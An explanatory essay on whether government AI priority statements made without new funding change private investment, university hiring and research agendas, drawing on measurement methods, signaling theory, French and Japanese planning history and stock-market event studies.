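# Government Priority Statements Without Funding: Their Effect on Private AI Investment and Research

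## What counts as signaling without funding, and how its effect is measured

On February 11, 2019, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that launched the American AI Initiative and told federal agencies to make artificial intelligence (AI) a priority in their research. It provided no new money, and the administration held that appropriating funds was up to Congress (Associated Press, 2019).

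An unfunded priority statement is an official text or speech that names a field as a national priority but provides no new public money for it. A government that issues one may still hope to influence investors, universities and laboratories by signaling, which means affecting their decisions through the information in the statement, without paying or compelling them. The effect is hard to measure, partly because few statements come without other government action and partly because governments tend to name fields that are already growing.

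Such statements are common in AI policy. In *Building an AI World* (2018), CIFAR, the Canadian research charity that leads the country's AI strategy, counted 18 AI strategies. It classed nine as fully funded and nine as guiding documents for later policy. In the second edition, Kung (2020) counted 28 strategies as of January 2020. Kung found no funding figure for eight of the 16 that governments had published since the first edition, including the American one.

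### From words to funding

What stands behind a statement varies a good deal, and five steps cover most of the range.

The lowest level of signaling consists of statements alone. In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates federal science policy, published *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The plan lists seven strategies for AI research, the fourth of which is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. It contains no research agenda for any individual agency, and the Council left agencies to pursue the objectives within their existing missions and budgets.

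At the next level, a government orders its agencies to shift money they already have. In *Executive Order 13859—Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Trump told agency heads to budget an appropriate amount for AI, "subject to the availability of appropriations". In a July 2026 memorandum, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Russell Vought, the budget director, asked agencies to raise the share of foundational research and to favor the physical sciences and engineering, within the budget levels already set for them. Such orders put public money into the named field by reducing the share for other fields, without changing the government's overall spending.

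The third step is a government statement that is funded later, and American semiconductor policy is a clear example. A defense act that became law on January 1, 2021 authorized incentives for building chip factories in the United States, but Congress appropriated no money for them. More than a year later, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *The CHIPS for America Act* that the programs existed "on paper". The money came on August 9, 2022, when President Joe Biden signed an act that appropriated $52.7 billion, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023). A company that decided to build a plant during the nineteen months between the two acts may have been responding to money it expected, but a researcher who looked only at the 2021 act would attribute the decision to the unfunded law.

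A government can also back its words with the threat of regulation. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary system through which AI companies give the government early access to new models. The threat here is implied at most, because the order expressly withholds any authority to create mandatory licensing, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The law firm Ropes & Gray nonetheless subtitled its *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) "A Voluntary Framework with Mandatory Implications", and pointed to the classified benchmarks and pre-release review window that the order establishes. The White House then decided to share the framework's details only with participating companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. That limits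 the framework's use as a signal, because investors outside that group cannot respond to terms they have not seen.

At the top of the scale is the funded program. Germany allocated €500 million to its AI strategy in the 2019 federal budget.

Real announcements often fit more than one step. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI and asked AI companies to be transparent. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also cites £500 million from the latest Budget for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defenses and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Because that money came from a separate decision, coding the announcement as either words only or funded would leave out part of what happened.

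Funding figures can mix money already allocated with money only planned. Germany's €500 million was an allocation, while the €3 billion usually cited with it was intended spending for the years up to 2025. The survey *European Strategy on AI* (2020) found the same mixture across Europe. Of 11 national strategies with usable investment plans, seven reported investment packages, some describing spending already under way and others future plans. This ambiguity carries over into any study that compares "funded" with "unfunded" strategies.

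### Who pays when the speaker does not

"Unfunded" is a fact about the body that speaks. The bodies that respond may have plenty of money.

In the United States, priority statements and the money for them can come from different branches of government. When Axios asked how the administration would fund its 2019 AI initiative, a senior official answered that money was the purview of Congress (*On AI, Trump orders all hands on deck*, 2019). William Carter, a technology policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, pointed out that the White House could still move existing money around. The government was already funding AI research before the initiative, and the National Science and Technology Council estimated that about $1.1 billion went to unclassified R&D in AI-related technologies in 2015.

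In other countries, one level of government may announce a priority while another funds it. Central and local governments in China both spend heavily on AI research, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), so a central plan such as the 2017 one can prompt spending that never appears in the central budget. Kratsios and Vought hope for a similar effect on a smaller scale, and want agencies to favor projects to which states, local governments, industry or philanthropy also contribute.

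Suppose a national government names AI a priority, a province responds by subsidizing AI start-ups, and private investors follow the subsidies. The statement set these events in motion, so it is fair to say that it had an effect. But the investors responded to public money, so their behavior is not evidence that the statement alone would have moved them. A study can therefore estimate a statement's total effect well and still leave the effect of signaling unknown.

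### Three outcomes and the data for each

Private and academic actors could respond in three ways: venture capital funds and companies could invest more in the named field, universities could hire in it and open programs, and laboratories could change what they study. (Venture capital is money invested in young, risky companies in return for a share of ownership.)

Investment has the richest data, and most of it comes from a few related sources. For *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*, Kerry and Mishra (2026) of the Brookings Institution used Quid, a search platform that draws on company and deal records from Capital IQ and Crunchbase. They kept companies with tags such as "AI" or "machine learning" that had raised more than $1.5 million between 2014 and 2025. Stanford University's annual AI Index report used the same three sources for its 2020 figures.

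Such data have several weaknesses for measuring the effect of signaling. The minimum excludes the smallest start-ups, which may be the companies for which an official signal matters most. The tags allow a software company to enter the series by starting to describe itself as an AI company, without doing anything new. The totals also swing widely. China had an exceptionally high level of private AI investment in 2018, but two years later its level was less than half the American one. In 2025, private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to the Stanford figures that Whittaker summarizes in *AI and the Economy*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* stresses that a small number of companies and deals account for much of the money, so one very large funding round can shift a national total by more than a speech plausibly could. Deal counts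 are less affected by this than dollar totals.

There is less data on universities. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists measures that governments propose for tracking their own strategies, including the numbers of AI researchers, postgraduates in AI-related areas and postgraduate programs. These numbers change slowly because universities need years to approve and fill a program. Counts of researchers also combine new appointments with professors who have started to call their existing work AI. Job advertisements would show a change in hiring sooner.

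For research agendas, the usual evidence is papers and patents. The same set of indicators includes both, with publications sorted by topic. The sorting is essential because a total shows how much people are building but not whether they have changed subject. One such total is the 5.6 million open-source AI projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, which Stanford HAI reports in the research chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*. Company laboratories are harder to track because they need not publish what they work on.

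AI safety research, meaning research intended to make AI systems understandable, reliable and controllable, is particularly hard to pick out in investment data. The largest category in Kerry and Mishra's data, with 41.55% of all funding, combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. Safety funding could double or disappear without noticeably changing the total for a category that large.

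### Additionality, selection and comparison

Additionality is the part of an investment or activity that would not have happened without a policy. If companies invest 180 in a field after a government names it a priority, and would have invested 170 anyway, the additionality is 10.

Officials already use the idea in budgeting. Kratsios and Vought told agencies that want to significantly expand later-stage development to justify "why such activities would not occur absent Federal support". Their memorandum also sets a target for private contributions to prizes of at least three dollars for every federal dollar. This ratio is a weaker measure, because a company can contribute money it was going to spend anyway.

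Additionality also depends on whether one measures AI investment or total private investment. A fund with a fixed amount to invest may respond to a priority statement by moving money from biotechnology to AI, which adds to AI investment but not to the total.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the statement, and the level of investment before it is a misleading substitute because of the selection problem. Governments tend to name fields that are already growing, so later growth may not be due to the statement. The drafters of the 2016 plan stated their assumption that industry investment in AI would continue to grow, since recent commercial successes had raised the returns that companies expected. A comparison of private AI investment before and after October 2016 would have shown a large increase, much of which the drafters had expected to happen anyway.

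Governments also sometimes prioritize declining fields, and a before-and-after comparison can then make a useful policy look useless. Congress, for example, took up semiconductors after the American share of world chip-making capacity had fallen from about 36% in 1990 to about 10% in 2020.

The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. In an invented example, two similar fields each attract 100 in investment. The government names only the first as a priority, and investment grows to 180 in the first and 160 in the second. The estimated effect of the statement is the first field's growth of 80 minus the second's growth of 60, or 20. A naive estimate would attribute all 80 to the statement.

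The estimate of 20 is correct only if the two fields would have grown equally without the statement and the statement did not affect the unnamed field. Neither condition can be observed in the data. In all four histories below, the named field ends at 180, the unnamed field ends at 160, and the estimate is 20.

| What happened | Named field without the statement | Unnamed field without the statement | True effect on the named field | True effect on both together |
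|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fields would have grown alike, and the statement moved only the named one | 160 | 160 | 20 | 20 |
| Investors shifted 10 from the unnamed field to the named one | 170 | 170 | 10 | 0 |
| The statement also drew 10 of new money into the unnamed field | 150 | 150 | 30 | 40 |
| The named field was already on a faster path | 180 | 160 | 0 | 0 |

Relabeling produces the same figures as the second history. If companies worth 10 change their descriptions to match the government's chosen word, the estimate is 20 even though no investor has acted differently.

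Researchers can check whether the named field was already growing faster by running the same calculation on earlier years. If the named field had risen from 70 to 100 in the previous period and the other from 85 to 100, the method would yield an "effect" of 15 for a period with no statement. Most of the later 20 would then look like the continuation of an old trend. Finding no such effect in earlier years is reassuring but not conclusive, since officials may name a field because they have heard of a breakthrough that investors are about to hear of as well.

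Timing can also cause errors. If a budget, tax change or new technology that favors the named field arrives at the same time as the statement, the estimate of 20 includes its effect. This is the most damaging error for a study of signaling. If investors learn of the statement before it is published, the starting figure of 100 already includes part of their response, and the estimate is too low.

When the two groups start from different levels, the estimate depends on whether growth is measured in units or percentages. Suppose the unnamed field had grown from 50 to 80, the same 60% growth as before. The estimate would then be 50 units (the named field's gain of 80 minus the unnamed field's gain of 30), but still 20 percentage points of growth. American private AI investment is 23 times the Chinese figure, so a comparison between the two countries can depend heavily on this choice.

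Finally, two fields are too few to show whether a gap of 20 is larger than the gaps that arise by chance. A convincing study needs many named and many unnamed cases, but fewer and fewer countries lack a national AI strategy. The list in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) has 37 countries with a national strategy between Argentina and Kenya alone. Researchers can instead compare countries that adopted a strategy early with those that adopted one late, or study other industries in which governments named some fields but not related ones.

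## Why words alone could change an investor's decision

Comparing the fields a priority statement names with those it leaves out can detect the statement's effect but can't explain it. An explanation has to start with a single investor. An unfunded statement doesn't change a project's cost or the size of its payoff, so it can only work by changing what the investor expects to happen. Often the investor is unsure what other investors will do.

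### A project that pays only if others invest

Suppose a company is considering a factory for a new kind of AI chip. The factory costs 10. It returns 30 if complementary firms also invest, for example by writing software for the chip or building data centers around it, and nothing if they do not. If p is the chance that the other firms invest, the expected profit is 30p − 10, which is positive when p exceeds one third. The table shows how three statements might change the company's estimate of p.

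| Estimate of p before | Estimate after | Expected profit before | Expected profit after | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | −7 | −4 | None: the company stays out |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −2.5 | +2 | The company enters |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | +5 | +9.5 | None: the company was entering anyway |

The statement in the top row doubles the company's estimate but doesn't change its decision. The statement in the bottom row leads to no additional investment, although the company might well credit the government if asked in a survey.

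The top row requires stronger evidence than the middle one, even though its estimate rises by less. In the middle row, moving from 0.25 to 0.40 doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. That is reasonable only if the company thinks the government is twice as likely to make the statement when the other firms are going to invest as when they are not. In the top row, moving from 0.10 to 0.20 multiplies the odds by 2.25, from 1:9 to 1:4. A statement that doubles every company's odds changes the decisions only of companies whose estimate was already between 0.20 and 0.33.

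The chip may also fail for scientific reasons. If it has a 50% chance of working, the company needs to be more than two-thirds sure of the other firms before it enters. If it has a 30% chance of working, even certainty about the other firms is not enough, because the company needs an overall chance of success above one third. Assurance about other investors therefore cannot make investment worthwhile in a field whose main obstacle is scientific.

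### Cheap talk

Whether a statement can double anyone's odds depends on why officials made it. An unfunded priority statement is close to what economists call cheap talk: messages that cost nothing to send, do not bind the sender and cannot be verified.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) starts with an employer who has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so the employer learns nothing from her claim. Making the claim takes no money or effort in either case, but only in the first would Sally be harmed by misleading the employer.

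Governments' interests probably overlap only partly with investors'. Officials do not want investors to invest in a hopeless field, because the failure would embarrass the government. But they may want more investment than investors would choose, since the country gets jobs and spillovers while investors bear the losses. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in such cases the better-informed party reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof, and the theorem stands.

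A small example shows why the ranges appear. Suppose a field's promise is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only officials know it. Investors want to commit an amount equal to the promise, and officials want them to commit 0.1 more. Investors wouldn't believe exact reports, because officials would have reason to inflate them. But officials can credibly call fields below 0.3 "ordinary" and fields above it "priority". Investors then commit the average of each range, which is 0.15 for an ordinary field and 0.65 for a priority field. For a field at exactly 0.3, officials want investors to commit 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. They therefore prefer the smaller commitment for fields below 0.3 and the larger one for fields above it, so they gain nothing by mislabeling a field.

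In this example, 70% of all fields are priorities, and the label raises investors' estimate only from 0.50 to 0.65. If officials want 0.25 more than investors do, the cutoff for the label drops to zero, so every field gets it and investors learn nothing from it. When a government names a dozen priorities at once, investors have good reason to suspect that the label carries little information.

Honest talk has no effect if listeners ignore it. Farrell and Rabin point out that it is always consistent for the listener to ignore the speaker and for the speaker, knowing this, to talk nonsense. They find this absurd between people who share a language, since most listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe what was said.

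### Costly signals

A speaker with a reason to lie can still be convincing by doing something that would not be worthwhile for a liar. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) made this argument about education. The key condition, as LSE's *Signaling and Screening* (2009) summarizes it, is that more productive people can acquire the signal more easily. Suppose employers pay graduates 2 and everyone else 1, and the effort of earning a degree is equivalent to losing 0.75 in pay for an able student and 1.5 for a less able one. Only the able student gains from the degree, so employers can treat it as evidence of ability even if it teaches nothing.

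The degree is informative because one student finds it harder to earn than the other. An investor learns little from a signing ceremony, because a government that only wants a headline can hold one as easily as a government that intends to support a field for a decade. Reallocating existing research money, as Kratsios and Vought asked agencies to do, is more informative because the fields that lose money complain, and a government that only wanted a headline would probably not think it worth the complaints. A short list of priorities is slightly more informative than a long one because each omission disappoints someone.

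### Focal points

A statement may also move investors without giving them any information about the field. In the chip example, suppose there are just two firms, each of which pays 10 to invest and receives 30 only if both invest. Each would then gain 20. But if each thinks the other has only a one-in-four chance of investing, both stay out, as each thought likely. They lack a reason to expect the better outcome.

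In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) defined a focal point as a clue that each person expects the other to notice and act on. He tested the idea by giving acquaintances written puzzles. In one, someone has lost $16, someone else has found it, and each must write down a claim without talking to the other. If the claims add up to more than $16, both get nothing. A respected mediator suggests $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder. All 15 respondents, eight playing the owner and seven the finder, followed the suggestion. The mediator had no money to offer and no power to punish, which is roughly the position of a government that names a priority without funding it. The sample was small and informal, and two people splitting $16 have a much simpler problem than an industry does.

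Schelling's other puzzles suggest that a focal point fails when it has many similar alternatives or when other details compete with it. When people had to pick a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads, the 11 who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads all picked different ones. In a puzzle about sharing a tax, most people divided it in proportion to the two incomes they had seen, but most went back to an equal split when Schelling added details about family size and spending. A priority in a long list, or one that competes with other ministries' priorities, has the same weakness.

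The effect of a priority statement also depends on the speaker's authority. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, considers two people who both want an asset worth 99 and each lose 1 if they fight over it. If a recognized arbitrator names one of them as the owner, the other does best by giving way, and nobody has to enforce the ruling. This works only if both agree on who has jurisdiction and when the decision is final. An American president who names a priority field while Congress controls the money only partly meets this condition, and investors must also consider that a successor may reverse the choice.

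Farrell and Rabin think people usually solve coordination problems by talking, and that an agreement tends to be better than a focal point because it fits the situation. But thousands of investors cannot all talk to one another, and a government's public statement reaches all of them at once. Each also knows that the others have heard it, which would not be true of identical private letters.

A firm's own promises may also be less believable than they seem. Farrell and Rabin discuss an example from the game theorist Robert Aumann in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, he gets 0 and the other gets 8, because he has the rabbits to himself. Hunting stag is worth the risk only to a hunter who is more than seven-eighths sure that the other will do the same. But each hunter gains if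 the other hunts stag, whatever he plans to hunt himself, so his promise to hunt stag is weak evidence that he will. A software company that would benefit from cheap chips whether or not it ever writes code for them is in the same position. An official who sells neither chips nor software may be easier to believe.

Aumann concluded that talk would achieve nothing in this game, while Farrell and Rabin suspected that it would help a good deal. Laboratory evidence gives Farrell and Rabin some support. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, people played three simple games with no information about their opponents, with cheap talk, or after seeing what their opponents had done in the previous round. Cheap talk produced more cooperation and coordination than no information, but it was far from perfect, and its value depended on the game.

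Talk has no effect when every company prefers that others pay for something that benefits all, because each does best by not contributing, whatever it expects the others to do. Its effect is also limited in a market with room for only one firm. Farrell (1987) showed in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* that talk helps potential entrants coordinate on who enters, but only partly if their interests conflict even slightly. A priority statement aimed at such a market could attract several firms when only one can survive.

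### When everyone relies on the same message

A statement can be a good focal point because everyone has heard it, but this can also give it too much influence. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) modeled people who want their actions to match an unknown fact, such as the true promise of a field, and also want to act like everyone else. Each person has a private estimate, and everyone sees the same public one.

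Suppose the two estimates are equally accurate. Someone who cared only about the truth would weight them equally. But a person guessing what others believe knows that they have all seen the public estimate, so the best guess about the average belief gives it three-quarters of the weight. For a guess about what others think others believe, the share is seven-eighths, and it keeps rising toward one. In equilibrium the public estimate has the weight

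α / (α + (1 − r)β),

where α is the precision of the public estimate (one divided by the variance of its error), β is the precision of each private one, and r, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about matching others. With equal precision and r = 0.75, the weight is 80%.

A public estimate can harm investors in this model even though they are neither foolish nor gullible. Private errors cancel out across many investors, but an error in the public estimate pushes everyone the same way. Suppose private estimates have a precision of 1, so that the average squared error without a public estimate is 1. If investors also had a public estimate with a precision of 0.25 and gave it the ideal weight of 20%, the error would fall to 0.8. With r = 0.75, they give it 50%, and the error rises to 1.25, which is worse than if the government had said nothing.

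Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that making the public estimate more precise can do harm only if its error variance is more than eight times that of the private estimates. If public and private estimates are equally precise, publishing is always better than silence. Morris, Shin and Tong (2006), in a reply under the same title, accepted this but noted that the precision needed to justify publishing can be high. The public estimate must be at least 2r − 1 times as precise as the private ones, which is half as precise when r is 0.75 and nine-tenths as precise when r is 0.95.

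Svensson's reassurance depends on central banks spending far more than any private agent on analyzing the economy, so it is harder to apply to technology. A ministry judging which kind of chip will succeed probably knows less than the funds that specialize in chips. Also, r is high in young industries where everyone waits for everyone else. Officials may also have formed their view from the same commercial successes that impressed investors. Morris and colleagues gave an example in which a more accurate public estimate can do worse than a less accurate one because it shares errors with the private estimates.

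In Morris and Shin's model, matching others has no value to society, but it does have value in an industry where software makes chips worth more. Angeletos and Pavan (2004), in *Transparency of Information and Coordination in Economies with Investment Complementarities*, found that clearer public information raises welfare in such cases, even if it makes total investment more volatile. Investors in their model give public information too little weight because none of them counts the benefit that their own investment brings to others.

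Their result changes when investors depend on one another so strongly that a project needs a minimum level of total investment to pay off fully, as in the chip example but with many firms. Sufficiently clear public information then makes two stable outcomes possible over a wide range of conditions, one where everyone invests and one where nobody does. Whether clarity helps depends on which outcome investors settle on. A prominent national list could therefore discourage investment in a field it omits, even if officials had no view of that field.

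### Forecasts and commitments

The same words can be a prediction or a promise, and investors may respond quite differently to each. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) calls the two Delphic and Odyssean guidance. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, is a forecast of the economy and of what the central bank will probably do. Odyssean guidance is a public commitment, named after Odysseus, who had himself bound to the mast so that he could not change his mind.

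In January 2012 the committee that sets American interest rates announced that it expected them to stay exceptionally low until late 2014. Investors could take this as a forecast of a weak economy for almost three more years, which was bad news, or as a promise to keep rates low even after a recovery, which was good news for anyone thinking of borrowing to invest.

Campbell and colleagues studied how professional forecasters reacted to earlier statements, from 1994 to mid-2007. When the committee unexpectedly pointed to higher future rates, forecasters lowered their predictions of unemployment and raised their predictions of inflation, the reverse of what tighter policy should cause. They apparently treated the statements at least partly as forecasts, concluding that the committee knew something good about the economy. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic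 Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, later attributed these reactions entirely to Delphic guidance. They also found that Odyssean guidance appears to have raised economic activity from late 2011 onward.

These studies are some of the best evidence that official words can move markets without immediate action. After the 2008 financial crisis, with rates already near zero, the committee's statements still moved bond yields about as they had before. But the committee was talking about an interest rate it would later set itself, whereas a government that declares AI a national priority is mostly talking about decisions that companies and universities will make.

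A government's promise is also hard to make credible because, once investors have built their factories, the government has what it wanted and keeping the promise is only a burden. Investors can foresee this. As Campbell and colleagues note, a central bank has only its reputation to hold it to its promises. A newly elected government has a weaker reputation than a central bank.

A believable promise of money would make the company in the chip example more willing to invest. Suppose the government promises to pay the company 5 if the complementary firms fail to invest. The expected profit becomes 30p + 5(1 − p) − 10, or 25p − 5, so the company enters if p is above 0.20 instead of 0.33. If the government promises the full 10, the company enters whenever p is above 0. If the promise brings in all the firms, the government pays nothing. However, companies would believe the promise only if the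 money were available, so it would no longer be a statement without funding.

### Which fields a statement can tip

An unfunded statement is most likely to change investors' decisions in a field where the technology probably works, returns depend on several kinds of firms investing at about the same time, and many investors are already close to entering. It also helps if the government rarely names priorities and knows or controls something that investors don't.

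This is a fairly narrow set. In a field that few people believe in, a statement leaves investors below their threshold, and in a booming field most of them are above it already. The selection problem narrows the set further, because governments tend to name booming fields. But every company that enters is also one of the complementary firms that others are waiting for, so a statement that persuades a few investors to enter can lead more to follow. A statement that just fails to persuade the first few will have no visible effect.

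### French planning after 1945

France made the most ambitious attempt to steer private investment with shared forecasts. In 1946 the government created a planning commission under Jean Monnet, which drew up a series of national plans, most of them covering four or five years. Officials, company executives and trade unionists met in committees, industry by industry, to estimate how much steel, electricity or machinery the country would need if it grew at a given rate. Economists call this indicative planning because the figures did not bind private companies.

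The reasoning was the same as in the chip example, but applied to a whole economy. A steelmaker will expand if it expects carmakers to expand, and carmakers will expand if they expect customers' incomes to rise. If all of them plan for 5% growth, they may produce it. Pierre Massé, who ran the commission from 1959 to 1966, described the plan as a market study for the whole country and a way of reducing uncertainty. In *The Theory of Indicative Planning* (1970), the British economist James Meade argued that such consultation could in principle remove firms' uncertainty about one another's plans, but not about inventions, foreign events or other outside shocks.

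The First Plan is a poor test of this theory, though it is often cited as the great success. It concentrated on a few basic sectors such as coal, electricity, steel and transport. The government was largely directing itself in these sectors, because the state owned the coal mines, the electricity company and the railways, and paid for much of the investment with public funds, including American Marshall aid.

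Private industry became more important in the later plans, but by then the state had a strong hold on credit. French companies relied heavily on loans, and public institutions supplied many of the long-term ones. The central bank and the Treasury influenced which other loans banks considered worth making. John Zysman argued in *Governments, Markets, and Growth* (1983) that French officials could steer industry because of this financial system. A company may therefore have expanded in line with the plan because it believed the forecast or because it wanted a loan.

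In *Industrial Planning in France* (1969), John McArthur and Bruce Scott found that the national plan had little influence on the strategies of large French companies. Direct dealings between individual companies and the ministries that could help or hinder them mattered far more. This is evidence that companies responded to credit and other favors rather than to the shared forecast. But it comes from companies' accounts of their own decisions, and executives may not notice how much a common growth forecast has shaped their expectations.

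International comparison does not support the case for the forecast either. West Germany grew faster than France in the 1950s without a national plan, so fast growth in the years of the French plans needs no special explanation. The comparison cannot show that planning was useless, because West Germany also had more war damage to repair.

The forecasts gradually lost their authority. As France opened its trade within the European Economic Community from the late 1950s, its companies' sales depended more on foreign customers and competitors, who did not sit on the committees. In 1963, halfway through the Fourth Plan, the government introduced an austerity program to fight inflation, which showed companies that officials would put the plan aside when it became inconvenient. The Sixth Plan, for 1971 to 1975, assumed annual growth of close to 6%, a figure made irrelevant by the 1973 oil shock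 and the recession that followed. *French Planning in Theory and Practice* (Estrin and Holmes, 1983) traces how planning lost its influence.

Once companies understood that a high growth forecast might encourage investment, they also had to wonder whether the government had chosen the number because it was likely or because it would attract investment. This is the problem Crawford and Sobel described, and it gets worse as a forecast becomes better known. A forecast also differs from a focal point like Grand Central Station because the outcome can prove the forecast wrong.

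### The visions of Japan's industry ministry

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) is a second case. In the 1950s it had much stronger tools than forecasts. It allocated scarce foreign currency, approved licenses for foreign technology and influenced lending by the state-owned Japan Development Bank. Chalmers Johnson's *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982) gives the ministry much of the credit for Japan's growth, and stresses these powers and the informal pressure that officials could exert because they had them.

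Japan dismantled many of the controls during the 1960s as it opened its economy. MITI then relied more on published "visions" of where industry should go. The vision for the 1970s called for a shift from heavy industry toward knowledge-intensive sectors such as computers. That vision is closer to an unfunded priority statement than anything in the French case, but the ministry still offered research subsidies, tax relief and cheap loans to favored industries.

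Companies had ignored MITI before. In the early 1960s it wanted to consolidate the car industry into a few groups and discourage new entrants. Honda, then a motorcycle maker, started producing cars anyway in 1963, and a bill to give MITI the legal power to reorganize such industries failed in parliament.

Economists disagree about whether the visions helped. Ryutaro Komiya, one of the editors of *Industrial Policy of Japan* (1988), thought the system's greatest value was the information that companies and officials exchanged in the ministry's advisory councils. That would fit the theory of focal points, but it is a close observer's judgment rather than a measurement.

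The best-known statistical test of Japanese industrial policy, Richard Beason and David Weinstein's *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan* (1996), examined cheap loans, subsidies, tariffs and tax relief between 1955 and 1990. It found that a disproportionate share of this support went to slow-growing industries, and found no evidence that the support raised productivity. These findings weaken the case for attributing the rise of Japanese electronics to MITI's foresight. They do not settle whether MITI's visions changed where private companies invested, because the study measured growth and productivity and had no separate measure of the visions.

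## How markets price expected government support

Growth figures are published too slowly to isolate the effect of a government plan or vision. Share prices can change within minutes of a statement, so researchers can observe how markets respond before any money arrives.

Investors may buy shares in a newly named priority field because the statement makes later subsidies, government purchases or favorable rules more likely, even if they learn nothing about the technology or about other investors. Suppose a company is worth 100 without a subsidy and 110 with one. If investors think there is a 20% chance of a subsidy, the company trades at 102. A statement that raises the chance to 50% lifts the price to 105, a gain of 2.9%. If investors already thought the chance was 45%, the same statement adds only 0.5%. The price change depends on how far the statement moves investors' expectations, so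 it can be tiny even when the support is valuable.

### Event studies

An event study compares a company's actual return on the day of an announcement with the return that the wider market's movement would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the company's shares usually move with the market, and α is their average return on a day when the market does not move. Researchers estimate both using data from before the announcement.

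Suppose α is 0.1% and β is 1.2. On the day of the announcement, the market rises 2% and the company's shares rise 5.5%. The predicted return is 0.1% + 1.2 × 2%, or 2.5%, so the abnormal return is 3%. The next day the market falls 1% and the shares fall 1.6%. The predicted return is −1.1%, so the abnormal return is −0.5%. Adding the two days gives a cumulative abnormal return of 2.5%.

Whether 2.5% is a lot depends on how much the shares usually fluctuate. If the standard deviation of the daily abnormal return is 1.5%, it is about 2.1% for a two-day total and about 6.9% for a 21-day total. A long window therefore captures slow reactions but hides small ones. Averaging over many companies reduces this noise, but by less than their number suggests when they belong to one industry and the same news moves them all.

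Choosing the window is also hard because investors often anticipate a policy. Pan and Peng (2024), in *The Pre-Announcement Drift in China*, found that Chinese shares tend to rise in the 48 hours before the announcement of top government meetings. A window that starts on the announcement day would miss that gain.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect weak price reactions. *Uncertainty about Government Policy and Stock Prices* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2010) models a government that mostly replaces policies that are working badly. Investors largely expect the changes that will help companies, so prices rise before the announcement. The effects of a new policy are also less certain than those of an old one, so investors who dislike uncertainty pay less for the same expected profit. On average, share prices in the model fall when the government announces a change. The model covers policies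 that affect the whole economy, but both mechanisms could apply to support for a single industry. A flat share price after an announcement is therefore weak evidence that investors think the policy is worthless.

### European energy and defense announcements

Bayer, Crippa and Genovese (2025), in *Energy transition, financial markets and EU interventionism*, studied six European Commission announcements made after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Three were packages of sanctions against Russia, and three were part of REPowerEU, the Commission's plan to replace Russian fuel and speed up the move to clean energy. The sample was 115 energy companies with headquarters or a main share listing in Europe, 66 in fossil fuels and 49 in renewables.

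The researchers compared each energy company's shares with those of a mix of large American companies, rather than with one market index. A statistical procedure picked the mix whose shares had best tracked the company's over the previous 60 trading days. American companies are affected by the same world events but depend less on European policy, so they make a better baseline.

| Announcement in 2022 | Renewable energy companies | Fossil fuel companies |
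|---|---|---|
| Second and third sanctions packages, February 25 and 28 | Up 3.3% to 3.6% | Up 2.3% to 2.5% |
| REPowerEU proposal, March 8 | Up more than 6% | Up about 1.5% |
| Fourth sanctions package, March 15 | Down | Down |
| Full REPowerEU plan, May 18 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Cap on fossil fuel producers' revenues, October 18 | Little change | Down slightly |

The most interesting result for unfunded statements is that shares rose on the outline the Commission proposed on March 8 but hardly moved in May, when it put a figure of about €300 billion on the plan. Investors may still have taken money into account in March by working out that such a plan would need a lot of it.

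Bayer and colleagues concluded that markets favor renewable energy companies when an announcement clearly commits the EU to clean energy, but not when the message is vague. Only one of the six announcements produced a large gap in favor of renewables, so this conclusion relies heavily on a single day. The United States also banned imports of Russian oil that day, which could have raised the value of any other source of energy. The researchers found much smaller effects on energy companies outside Europe, which makes the American ban a less likely explanation. The article is also slightly inconsistent about the size of the gain, giving 5.1% in its introduction and more than 6% in its results section.

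The gains soon reversed. If the proposal had permanently raised the profits that investors expected from renewables, prices should have stayed higher.

Earlier research on the Paris climate agreement of December 2015, which set goals without paying companies to meet them, gives mixed results. *Heard the news?* (Noailly, Nowzohour and colleagues, 2024) cites one event study in which American producers of green goods gained 10% in the week after the agreement, and another that found no significant effect on fossil fuel companies. It is hard to attribute the 10% gain to the agreement alone, because congressional leaders agreed that same week to extend federal tax credits for wind and solar power.

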